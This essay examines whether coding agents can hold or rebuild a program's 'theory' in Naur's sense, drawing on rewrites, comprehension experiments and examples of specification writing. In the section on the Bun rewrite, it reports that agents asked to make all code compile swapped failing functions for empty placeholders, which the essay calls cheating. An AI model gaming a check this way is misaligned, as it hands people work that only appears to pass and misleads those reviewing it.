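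The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, disagreeing with the people who had originally merged them. This is some evidence against Naur's view that people with a program's theory can tell whether a change fits. However, the maintainers might have forgotten the context, or the standards might have risen. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about details.

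### Thirty reasonable changes

Reviewing patches one at a time can miss the damage they do together. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, described such a case in a 2026 keynote quoted in intertwingly's *Partly in the Right* (2026). Designers at his company, 37signals, used AI to build the last features of version 5 of Basecamp, its project management program. He said each designer's pull request seemed reasonable, but 20 or 30 of them together left the program's structure full of holes, "a little like a Swiss cheese".

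His colleagues decided that AI wasn't good enough yet for this kind of work. Hansson called this "the wrong conclusion, clearly". He said the plan would probably have worked if they had waited for Anthropic's Claude Fable. But intertwingly argues that the damage was in how the pull requests fit together, which a reviewer looking at one at a time could not see. It also argues that a better model only produces more output to check.

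Nobody has rerun the project with the newer model, so Hansson's claim remains a guess. The figures in *SlopCodeBench* don't settle it either. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. intertwingly probably goes too far as well, because a good agent can read the changes already in the program. Suppose three designers at the clinic add a "remind me later" button, a rule against texting at night and a choice of language. If each pull request has its own code for deciding when a text goes out, an agent working on the third could find the first two and combine them. It couldn't do this if all three were still unmerged drafts, or if it didn't know that ten more similar features were coming.

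Basecamp wasn't a dead program, because its programmers were still at the company. The architecture apparently suffered because nobody who had the theory was considering the changes together. But an agent has also helped to tidy the same codebase. The programmer Jorge Manrubia, also quoted by intertwingly, used one to unify the code for pagination and drag-and-drop across twelve years of Basecamp's JavaScript. The job took him a week, and he says it would once have taken months. He checked the result by clicking through dozens of screens, and he still does the high-level design himself. Agents can add clutter, but evidently they can also clear it up when somebody has decided what the structure should be.

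### The large rewrites of 2026

In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky warned software companies never to rewrite their code from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting, and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun. If agents can rebuild half a million lines in days, Naur's worry about inheriting a program might seem out of date.

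Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, was 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. It kept having memory bugs, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of it into Rust in 11 days, using about $165,000 worth of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

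Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it write the answers down as a guide. Then up to 64 sessions ran at a time. One agent translated a file, and at least two others looked for mistakes. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents, reading their output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for every part to compile, the agents began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders, so he changed the instructions to stop it.

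The agents also had a very good way to check their work. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made more than a million checks. Some readers suspected that the agents had passed by weakening the tests. Sumner replied on Hacker News that they had not deleted or skipped any existing test or removed any of its checks.

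Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and the code inside it out of release builds. One `debug_assert!` line added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed, so automatic reloading worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users.

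The translated program works in practice. Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. It is less clear how the program will hold up as people change it. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out on July 27 that Bun still had no numbered release in Rust, more than ten weeks after the merge, and that open pull requests from its bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in under three weeks. The backlog could mean that the code has serious problems, or only that agents propose fixes faster than people can review them.

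GitHub's rewrite was more gradual. In about 14.5 weeks, the company moved its Copilot runtime, which runs Copilot's agent sessions, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Toub led the work, his teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software, and the agents cost roughly $120,000. No human read all of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes an incremental process with automated tests, human review and 128 pull requests. The old and new code could call each other, so GitHub could replace one part at a time and keep releasing the product.

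Smaller projects have followed the same pattern. In *Grit*, GitHub co-founder Chacon reports that agents ported the version-control program Git to Rust and that the result passes Git's entire test suite. When 37signals had an agent rewrite the engine of a terminal screensaver, a script compared the output of the old and new versions for all 37 visual effects.

### Why a port is not a revival

All of these projects had a working original to copy. intertwingly notes that a request to port a program is only a few words long, and the existing system supplies the rest. Whenever an agent is unsure what the new version should do, it can run the old one or read its code. A new feature has no original, so somebody has to decide what it should do.

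Bun wasn't dead in Naur's sense, either. Its designer chose the method, recognized the placeholders as cheating, and judged when the result was good enough to merge. He also told the agents to keep the old structure so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust code. The port preserved the team's theory by changing as little as possible, which is the opposite of what Naur advised for a dead program.

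Agents could probably port a dead program too, if it had enough tests. Suppose everyone who built the clinic's program had left, and an agent translated it into Rust. The new version would send reminders 48 hours ahead, like the old one, and still nobody would know why. If the clinic then asked for reminders at short notice, the developers would be no better able to make the change than before the translation.

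The ports count against a pessimistic view of what agents can get from code. To translate 1,448 files with only 19 known faults, the agents had to follow many details of how Bun works. But they did not have to decide where anything new belonged, which is what Naur thought a team without the theory could not do.

### A test of revival

To test revival, researchers would need a program that no model has seen, with developers who are willing to stand aside and pretend to have left. A company's private program would do. The researchers would take its code from a year ago and collect the next ten requests that its users made, in the users' own words. Four groups would then carry out the requests in order, each using the same coding agent and building on its own earlier changes:

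- *Readers* get the code, tests, documents and history, but no contact with the developers.
- *Askers* get the same material and can put questions to the developers.
- *Starters* get it too, but first discard the program and write a new one, as Naur advised.
- *Owners* are some of the original developers, working with the agent as they normally would.

Other developers of the program would judge whether each change fits the program, without knowing which group made it. Their verdicts on the owners' changes would show how strict they are, as the verdicts on human patches did for METR. Tests would check behaviour separately, since a change can fit well and still contain a bug.

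The judges might prefer code that looks like their own, so the experiment also needs a measure of decay that doesn't depend on taste. After the tenth request, the researchers would give all four versions of the program to fresh agents, with the same eleventh request and no other help. If the readers' version had decayed, agents should fail more often or need more steps on it than on the owners' version. Using the same request for every version avoids the main problem with *SlopCodeBench*, where later requests may have been harder.

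Naur would expect the readers to fall behind the askers and the owners, and to fall further behind with each change. If the readers kept up, then a team could rebuild enough of the theory from the texts for programs of that kind. If they fell behind, the researchers could write down the answers that the askers had received and give them to a new group of readers. If the new group kept up, then the first readers had lacked only knowledge that nobody had written down. If the new group also fell behind, that would be the first good evidence for Naur's stronger claim, that part of a theory can't be conveyed in documents at all.

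The test would need more than one program, because a single program's documents might be unusually good or bad. Twelve programs would give 480 changes to judge, plus any made by a second group of readers. METR's four maintainers reviewed 343 patches, though most were small. Agents would now do most of the programming. The hardest part would probably be finding twelve teams willing to watch without helping while someone else changes their program.

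## Who understands the program when agents write it?

The revival test needs people who know a program well enough to judge whether a change fits it. If agents write most of the code, a team may have nobody like that, even if no one has left. The team's documents then get worse too, because somebody has to notice that the clinic's specification lacks the rule about short-notice appointments before anyone can add it. And when an agent delivers the sick-day texts as a separate script, somebody has to notice that the script contains its own copy of the daily limit.

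Developers still consider themselves responsible for the code that agents write. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 people, most of whom used coding agents. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. However, developers can be accountable for code without understanding it.

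### Three kinds of debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to going into debt, because a team gets its product out sooner and pays for it later, when the code is hard to change. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, extends the comparison. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three kinds:

- *Technical debt* is in the code. Shortcuts and poor structure make the program harder to change.
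- *Cognitive debt* is in people. It is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own software, which Storey identifies with Naur's theory.
- *Intent debt* is in documents. It is the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult.

Naur held that a program died when its team dissolved. With cognitive debt, a program can also die more slowly, as the team stays together but gradually loses its theory of the program.

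Storey's example is a team of students on her entrepreneurship course. They had been adding features quickly, but by the eighth week simple changes were breaking unrelated parts of the product, and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

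This is one anecdote, and Storey doesn't say how much of the code AI had written. Student teams in a hurry surely got into this state before there were agents, but her argument for why AI makes it worse is plausible. People who write code by hand, even badly, learn something about the program because they have to work out what the code should do, a step they can skip when they accept generated code.

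Storey also argues that the debts make each other worse. Newcomers can't understand a system if nobody recorded its purpose, and developers who don't understand its intent can't write specifications or record decisions. The second claim matters more for documents, but people can state a program's goals without understanding its code. They need to understand the code only to state the constraints it imposes. The clinic's manager can explain the choice of 48 hours without having seen any code, but she couldn't write "Never delete rows from `reminders`", because that rule comes from how the program produces its monthly report.

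### Looking for planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether developers understand generated code less well than code they wrote themselves. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Every participant worked under every condition (a crossover design), so the experiment could compare each person's results across conditions.

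The study used three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task without a language model, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the remaining one. Which task went with which condition varied between participants. A solution had to pass the researchers' tests before the participant could move on.

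The researchers had not told participants that they were studying comprehension. They then planted errors in the code, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, and asked participants to find them by reading. They planted four errors in each of a participant's own two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

| Code | Errors found | Average time spent searching | Estimated time per error found |
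|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Generated | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The last column adjusts for the task, the order and the participants' experience. After this adjustment, participants were about 22% faster with their own code than with generated code, but the uncertainty range is 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be tiny. The gap between generated and unseen code is much clearer, so prompting a model and checking its answers evidently taught participants a good deal about the code.

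Participants also produced a solution much faster with the model, in about 14 and a half minutes instead of almost 25. They then took half a minute longer to search for errors and missed 12 more in total, out of 140. For programs this small, that seems a good trade, unless one of the missed errors has serious consequences.

Memory accounted for part of the advantage of self-written code. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. A person can notice that a line looks different without understanding what it does, and that kind of memory may not last. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that participants who rated their own understanding higher also found errors faster, which suggests that the search measured more than recall.

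Participants also took longer to find errors when more of their final code came straight from the model, or when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both performed especially badly. This analysis was unplanned, and nobody assigned participants to copy and paste, so the ones who did may have been less interested or less able to begin with. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described passing the tests and moving on as "a problem for my future self".

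The experiment was very different from a real project with a coding agent. Each task required a single method (one named piece of a program). The model was Qwen3-32B, a small model run on the researchers' own computer with its reasoning mode off. It had failed on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials when given only the description of the grade task, so participants had to get involved. With a better model, they might have learned less because they would have had nothing to fix, or they might have understood the code more easily because it would have been closer to what they expected.

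### Recognizing code and predicting what it does

An agent that edits files directly leaves its user less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave them at most five generic lines at a time, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code:

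| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

When agent users had to pick out their own code, they scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But the groups did about equally well on the last type of question, which is the closest to what Naur meant by a theory. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved but not the code behind it.

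The students then had to add three features with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did about as well as the others. The agent users had started from more complete code, and Balepur and colleagues calculate that their weaker comprehension roughly cancelled this advantage. That calculation can't establish cause, because the experiment randomized which tool students used, not how well they understood the code. The chatbot users had also just practiced with the chatbot for up to 50 minutes, while the agent users had a five-minute warm-up.

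*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured how well people learned a new tool. It gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, and let half of them ask a chat model for help. The half with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz about Trio and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, perhaps because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

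Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. The four who only had the model write code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others then asked questions about the code it had written for them, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to support a conclusion, but the idea that asking such questions helps is worth testing. We can learn little from the quiz about cognitive debt in Storey's sense, since a developer can know a library thoroughly and still not know why the clinic's program marks reminders as cancelled.

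Other studies found no overall loss. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people and, as Oertel and colleagues summarize it, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. The participants who let the AI steer did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain their work or transfer what they had learned. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 15 programmers changing an unfamiliar old codebase worked faster and passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, but understood the codebase no better and no worse. Both studies were small and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

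Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people remember and recognize less of their code when a model writes it, but much weaker evidence that they lose the theory of the program. The participants worked alone, mostly on code that was new to them, whereas Storey is concerned with what a team knows after months. Oertel, Balepur and Shen and their colleagues also didn't ask anyone to write a specification, so Storey's claim that writing one requires understanding the program remains untested.

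### How much detail does a developer need?

Goedecke agrees that even a conscientious developer who uses agents ends up understanding the program in less detail. He doesn't think this is a disaster, because every mental model omits something. Before agents, a developer who knew every line of her own program probably didn't know every line of the libraries it used, how the operating system managed its processes, or which machine instructions the processor executed. Goedecke now knows what the main components of a system do and how data moves between them, and often leaves the details of a smaller part to the agent.

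Storey grants much of this. She writes that a team's understanding may not need to reach the details of the code, and that nobody has ever had to understand a whole system alone. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) allows for it too, because it defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires. By that standard, a clinic developer who can't recall how the scheduler's main loop is written has no cognitive debt, as long as she knows that every text has to count towards the daily limit. Oertel and colleagues tested the kind of detail that Goedecke would leave to an agent, such as an off-by-one error in a loop.

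Goedecke says he still has a theory, and cites as evidence that he accepts only about a tenth of what his agents produce. When an agent's work doesn't fit his understanding of the system, he stops the agent or tells it what it failed to consider. When the work looks plausible, he explores the code himself and tests the change by hand, and he still discards about half of it. He argues that if the theory weren't his own, he would accept most of the agents' work.

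But Goedecke's high rejection rate shows only that he has firm expectations, not that they are right. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. Goedecke also learned to judge systems in the years when he wrote every line by hand. A developer who has only reviewed agents' work might not be able to filter it as strictly. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, novices with an agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

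Some developers go further and stop reading the code. Goedecke has heard of engineers who pass every task to a model without building any understanding, and suspects that such engineers produce better work this way than they otherwise would. *Why write code in 2026* (Turnbull, 2026) describes the reasoning that if a team has good instructions, tests and automated reviews, even a weak model with no memory of the project can make an acceptable change, and looking at the code starts to seem ridiculous.

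Turnbull disagrees, although AI writes the vast majority of his own code. He once made a passing remark about storing something in the user's browser, while the rest of the program kept its data in a database. The agents treated the remark as a requirement and followed it so carefully that the code built around it probably tripled the program's length. No test would have failed. Turnbull discovered the problem only when he read the code, and he could correct it because he knew he hadn't really meant what he said.

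It is safer to leave code unread when porting a program, as GitHub did with its Copilot runtime, because developers can compare the result with the old version. Eleven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study likewise said they were more comfortable handing over work that was less critical, less complex or easy to check. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so a team that doesn't read the code has to rely on its specification and tests to catch a mistake like Turnbull's.

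### Remedies, mostly untested

Tavantzis and colleagues collected advice on cognitive debt from 76 sources, mainly articles by working programmers. A common proposal is a comprehension gate, a rule that a person must be able to explain a change before anyone merges it. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Other sources recommend keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, holding regular walkthroughs of code that agents wrote, and recording the reasons for decisions.

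The review collects this advice but doesn't test it. Its search terms also favoured people who think there is a problem, because developers who see no problem are unlikely to write about "loss of understanding".

Some indirect evidence supports comprehension gates. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and others in which people who stored information outside their heads did better on a task but remembered less of the information in a surprise test. When people knew about the test in advance, the loss almost disappeared, even though they still had to store the information externally. A developer who expects to explain a change might likewise pay more attention to it. The later tests surprised most participants in both the Oertel and Balepur experiments, so the results may overstate the effect on developers who know they will have to maintain the code.

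AI can also explain the code. *TARS* (2026) describes an agent that explains code inside the editor and adapts to the reader. In a test with 18 participants, people understood code faster with it and found the work less demanding. But this result applies only to reading code in the moment. Storey warns that automatic explanations can make a team appear to understand code that nobody has thought through.

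Her own tool is meant to avoid this. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a web-based map of a program. Each waypoint on the map is something worth knowing about, such as a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question. A developer links the waypoints, arranges some of them into a tour and writes a commentary to connect them. A tour of the clinic's reminders might start with the waiting list, continue to the choice of 48 hours and the code that applies it, and end with the open question of short-notice appointments.

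AI skills compare the map with the code and recent changes, point out what is missing or out of date, and ask the developer about it. They normally don't write the explanations. Storey believes that the developer comes to understand the program by choosing what matters and putting it into words, so she deliberately leaves that work to the developer.

She acknowledges that she hasn't tested this yet. She plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both together, and to check whether writing a tour improves the author's own understanding. So far the evidence is her own six months of using the tool. One evening she made more than 20 changes with AI's help and recorded none of them in her map. The next day, a skill reported that she had given each student team its own site and database. Her documents still listed a contradictory decision as accepted, so a new colleague reading the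 map would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

That is a good argument for having AI check documents against code, but it is less informative about the value of writing them by hand. Storey found writing them tedious even with help, and she put off answering the skill's questions for several days, but she reports that the record helped her resume the work some weeks later.

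## Which goals can a document carry, and which can it not?

Storey found writing explanations tedious even with a tool to prompt her, so it helps to know which sentences are worth the effort. Some sentences give almost any reader enough information to act correctly, but others do so only for a reader who already knows a lot about the program or the people who want it.

Suppose a company mails its subscribers a bag of coffee every month. They pay for a year at a time, and subscriptions renew automatically. The company asks an agent to add a way to cancel and gives it a document with six sentences about the feature. The table lists them roughly in order of how much a reader must already know. The last row has no sentence because nobody thought of the case.

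| Kind of goal | Sentence in the document | What the reader must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable behaviour | Customers who cancel get a refund within 14 days. | What the words mean at this company |
| Prohibition | Never charge a customer who has cancelled. | What counts as a charge |
| Reason | Don't offer discounts to people who are cancelling, because people who can leave easily often come back. | What makes leaving harder |
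| Priority | Make cancelling quick, but prevent people from cancelling by mistake. | How much delay is worth one mistake fewer |
| Quality | Keep the code simple. | How the team thinks about the program |
| Relevance | When somebody cancels, update everything that depends on the subscription. | What the company does outside the program |
| Unforeseen case | None. The recipient of a gift subscription cancels it. | What the company would want |

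### Refunds and charges

The instruction "Customers who cancel get a refund within 14 days" is ambiguous, though it looks complete. One agent might write a program that refunds everyone who cancels and pays them within 14 days. Another might write one that refunds only customers who cancel within 14 days of paying. A customer who pays on 1 March and cancels on 1 June would get a refund only from the first program.

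A test can settle this by setting up that customer, cancelling on 1 June and checking the amount of the refund. The agent can then get the behaviour right without knowing why the company chose 14 days. But somebody first has to notice that the sentence can be read two ways. If one agent writes both the code and the test from it, the agent will probably read it the same way both times, and the test will pass even if the company meant something else.

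Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case in which engineers and programmers read a requirement differently and nobody noticed. The computer controlling a chemical reactor had to "leave all controlled variables as they were" if a fault occurred. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as a valve setting. A fault occurred just after the program had opened the valve to add more catalyst, and the reactor overheated. Any test the programmers had written from their own reading would have passed.

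"Never charge a customer who has cancelled" can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a customer orders an extra bag in April and cancels before the company bills her for it at the end of the month. One agent blocks only the yearly renewal. Another also blocks the bill for the bag, so the company gives the bag away. A test can settle this case too, but "never" also covers every other customer and order of events, such as someone who cancels while a payment is going through, or who cancels, rejoins and cancels again.

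### Proving that it never happens

A formal proof can cover all of these cases. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that a programmer writes a specification in a formal language, then proves mathematically that the code always satisfies it, even in odd cases nobody thought to test. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents case studies of real bugs in SWE-bench projects, where a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from its later fix but the project's own tests don't.

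Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. In the process, it found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run code on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on the specified inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Ordinary fuzzing could not establish this. But an image library that turned every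 picture upside down could have the same proof, because the proof does not cover what the picture should look like.

The coffee company could likewise prove that its program never charges anyone after they cancel. If the formal specification counted every payment as a charge, the proof would be sound, but the company would still give away extra bags. A proof guarantees only that the code has the stated property, so somebody who knows how the company bills for coffee has to judge whether it wanted that property.

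A formal specification can be wrong even when it has a published standard to copy. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, examined Cryspen's code for the encryption standard ML-KEM and found that its formal specification had computed a different function from the official standard since August 2024. The mismatch went unnoticed because Cryspen's setup accepted the proof that the code matched the specification without checking it. A complete proof would have shown that the code matched the wrong function. Writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says he has learned to be precise about what the company verifies, against which specification and on what assumptions.

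Proofs also depend on things outside the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified compression library revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language the library was written in. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the cases above support their argument.

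### What a reason adds

Suppose the coffee company later asks for a survey about why people leave. One agent puts the survey on a page customers must get past to cancel. Another links to it in the email confirming the cancellation. Both follow the rule against discounts, so no test of that rule would distinguish between them.

The stated reason settles the question in favour of the email, because an extra page makes leaving harder. The reader has to know that extra pages are a nuisance, but most people do, and a language model was probably trained on thousands of complaints about them. The reason also suggests that a discount in an email a month later would be fine, since the customer has already left by then.

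Writing down the reason for a rule also helps when the reason turns out to be false. If the company finds that hardly anyone comes back, a reader who knows the reason can see that the rule should be reconsidered. The agent shouldn't simply drop the rule, though, because the company may have had a second reason that it didn't write down, such as advice from a lawyer.

Zigler (2026), in *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, recommends recording the reasons for a design and what to leave out, so that agents can make small decisions without asking. At a five-hour hackathon, he spent about two hours preparing 9,386 words of documents, including a long dictation about how he thinks students learn. Four agents then built a teaching platform in parallel, and its architecture needed no restructuring. This result fits his advice, but the hackathon had no comparison group. Zigler has worked in both education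 and software, so his documents may have been unusually good.

### Which of two good things matters more?

Making cancelling quick and preventing mistakes are both reasonable goals, but they conflict. One agent lets customers cancel with a single click. Another emails them a code that they have to type in. Suppose 1,000 people click "Cancel" each month, 20 of them by mistake, and the company estimates the following:

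| Design | Mistakes prevented per month | Extra time per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Single click | 0 | 0 seconds |
| Confirmation page | 15 | 3 seconds |
| Emailed code | 19 | 60 seconds |

Ranking the goals, the obvious way to write down a priority, would not select the three-second page that most companies would probably choose. If speed always comes first, the company gets the single click, even though the page would prevent most of the mistakes. If preventing mistakes always comes first, it gets the emailed code.

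The company needs to state how much of customers' time it is willing to use to prevent one mistake. The page takes 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 seconds of customers' time in total, or 200 seconds for each mistake it prevents. Moving from the page to the code takes another 1,000 × 57 = 57,000 seconds and prevents four more mistakes, which is almost four hours for each. The company could therefore write in the document, "Use up to ten minutes of customers' time to prevent one mistake", and an agent with these estimates would choose the page.

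Few companies know a figure like that in advance, and it would cover only these two goals. An example is usually easier to write: "We use a confirmation page. An emailed code is too much trouble." A reader can work out that a code by text message is also too much trouble, but she may still be unsure about making customers type the word "cancel". Somebody has to choose a design before a test can check that the program follows it.

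Shaw argues that a team should decide which properties matter for each project and how good each one has to be, because it can't perfect them all. She proposes recording every property with a value, a level of confidence and a source. The company might record that cancelling should take at most 30 seconds for 95% of customers, and give the source as "requirement". It might also record that cancelling now takes 22 seconds, and give the source as "measured". These labels would stop an agent from mistaking the current figure for a goal, but the agent still wouldn't know how many mistakes the company would accept to save ten seconds.

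### "Keep it simple"

The coffee program already lets customers pause their subscription while they are on holiday, which stops both deliveries and renewals. One agent implements cancelling as a pause with no end date. The program counts paused customers when it forecasts how many beans to buy, so the agent adds a line to leave out pauses with no end date. The change is four lines long. Another agent adds a new status, "cancelled", and changes five parts of the program to handle it. Both versions behave identically and pass the same tests.

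Whether the four-line version is simpler depends on what the team means by a pause. If a pause means that the customer is coming back, every new feature for paused customers, such as a message about new coffees to try on their return, will need another exception for pauses that never end. If a pause means only that no coffee goes out between two dates, the four-line version fits well, and the forecast is the part that doesn't.

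This kind of difference led Naur to say that simplicity has meaning only relative to a theory. He thought that calling a program simple means comparing it with alternatives that exist only in the programmer's understanding.

Agents weaken this argument, because an agent can write ten versions of the feature in a few minutes for anybody to read. Somebody still has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what a pause means and which features the company is likely to want next. A team can write down some of this. "A pause means that the customer is coming back" is enough to make this choice, whereas "Keep the code simple" is not. The first sentence states part of the theory, and to write it down, the team has to realize that a newcomer would need it.

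Teams also try to measure such qualities. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, describes how a team at OpenAI uses documents, tests and quality scores to pass its engineering taste on to agents. A score can detect a very long function or a duplicated refund rule. It would probably rate the four-line change highly regardless of what the team means by a pause.

### Naming what doesn't fit

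The architect Christopher Alexander met a similar difficulty with buildings. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) explains his view that designers can't directly perceive a good fit between a thing and its surroundings, only particular misfits, such as a leaking roof. A design fits when it has no misfits. The paper applies this to coding agents. A team lists the misfits it knows about and writes programs to detect them, instead of asking for code that fits. The coffee company's list might include "Two files calculate refunds" and "A pause has no end date".

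This approach can cover a lot. For their own project management system, Chen and Cheng built 28 automatic checks that block faulty changes, one of which applies 188 rules. They compare a language model to a builder who has learned from many traditions but grew up in none, so its work drifts towards whatever is common. A list of local misfits corrects some of that drift, and the agent doesn't need to know why each item is on the list.

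The quality of the list depends on who writes it. Alexander conceded that nobody can formalize the choice of misfits, and the same feature can be a misfit in one place and welcome in another. Chen and Cheng give the example of a draught, which one building culture treats as a defect and another as ventilation. Similarly, the endless pause is a misfit only if the team expects paused customers to return.

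Faults are also easier to notice in buildings than in programs. People living under a leaking roof see the leak and can often mend it themselves, whereas an endless pause causes no trouble until somebody builds the next feature for paused customers, perhaps a year later. Chen and Cheng therefore review every defect that gets past the checks, then extend the list, correct it, or record a decision about the defect. The design researcher Salustri objected that a list of faults can miss a repair that breaks something that used to work. Chen and Cheng answer by running every check again after each repair, which helps if the list covers what broke. They leave people to judge whether the specification fits the world.

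### What else does a cancellation affect?

"Update everything that depends on the subscription" requires the agent to judge what is relevant. One agent searches the code, then stops the deliveries and the renewal. Another finds that a friend received a free month for recommending this customer, and takes the month back. The company might want that, or it might strongly object. Neither agent knows that the roaster plans her work from a list somebody prints every Monday.

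A test can check the friend's free month once somebody has decided what should happen to it. An example, such as "The bean forecast depends on the subscription", would help an agent find similar cases in the code. A reason might help more. If the document explained that the company updates things so that it doesn't roast coffee nobody will drink, a good agent might ask how the roaster finds out. But nothing in the repository mentions the printed list, so a person has to tell the agent about it.

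Shaw distinguishes implicit context, which a reader could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and which people often haven't consciously put into words. The friend's free month is implicit, while the roaster's list is probably tacit, although one question could reveal it. Even the person responsible for a component may not know who depends on it. Shaw mentions an engineer, Binns, whose software collected data inside a semiconductor factory for its internal use. When he changed which data it collected, other people complained because they relied on data he had never published.

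Updating a document can reveal unrecorded facts. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026), a developer has to change a port number, which directs network traffic to a particular service, and thinks it excessive to go through the specification first. While doing so, the team discovers that the addresses for its main database and for the copy lead to the same machine, so only the port number separates writing data from reading it. No document had mentioned this. A careful colleague might have noticed it anyway, but a search for the old number would have shown only where it appeared, not what depended on it.

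### A gift that the recipient cancels

Suppose a woman buys her brother a year's coffee subscription, and he cancels it a week later because he doesn't drink coffee. The company has already clarified that customers get a refund if they cancel within 14 days of paying. One agent treats the brother as the customer and sends him the money. Another treats his sister as the customer, refunds her card and emails her that the subscription has ended. The existing tests pass either way, because in all of them the same person pays for the coffee and receives it.

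A stated reason helps somewhat. If the document explained that refunds exist so that nobody pays for coffee they don't want, it would follow that the sister should get her money back. But the reason doesn't settle whether the company should tell her that her brother rejected the gift, and she will find out anyway when the refund appears on her card. An example from another kind of subscription wouldn't help much unless it also involved two people with different interests.

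Perhaps the company has no answer because nobody there has ever thought about gifts that people don't want. A document would then have no intent to convey, whereas with the printed list somebody knew a fact and hadn't written it down. An experienced employee wouldn't know the answer either, but she would probably recognize that the decision was somebody else's. The most useful sentence may therefore be a general one, such as "Ask before you decide who gets money". It can cover cases that nobody foresaw, provided the agent recognizes that it is making such a decision.

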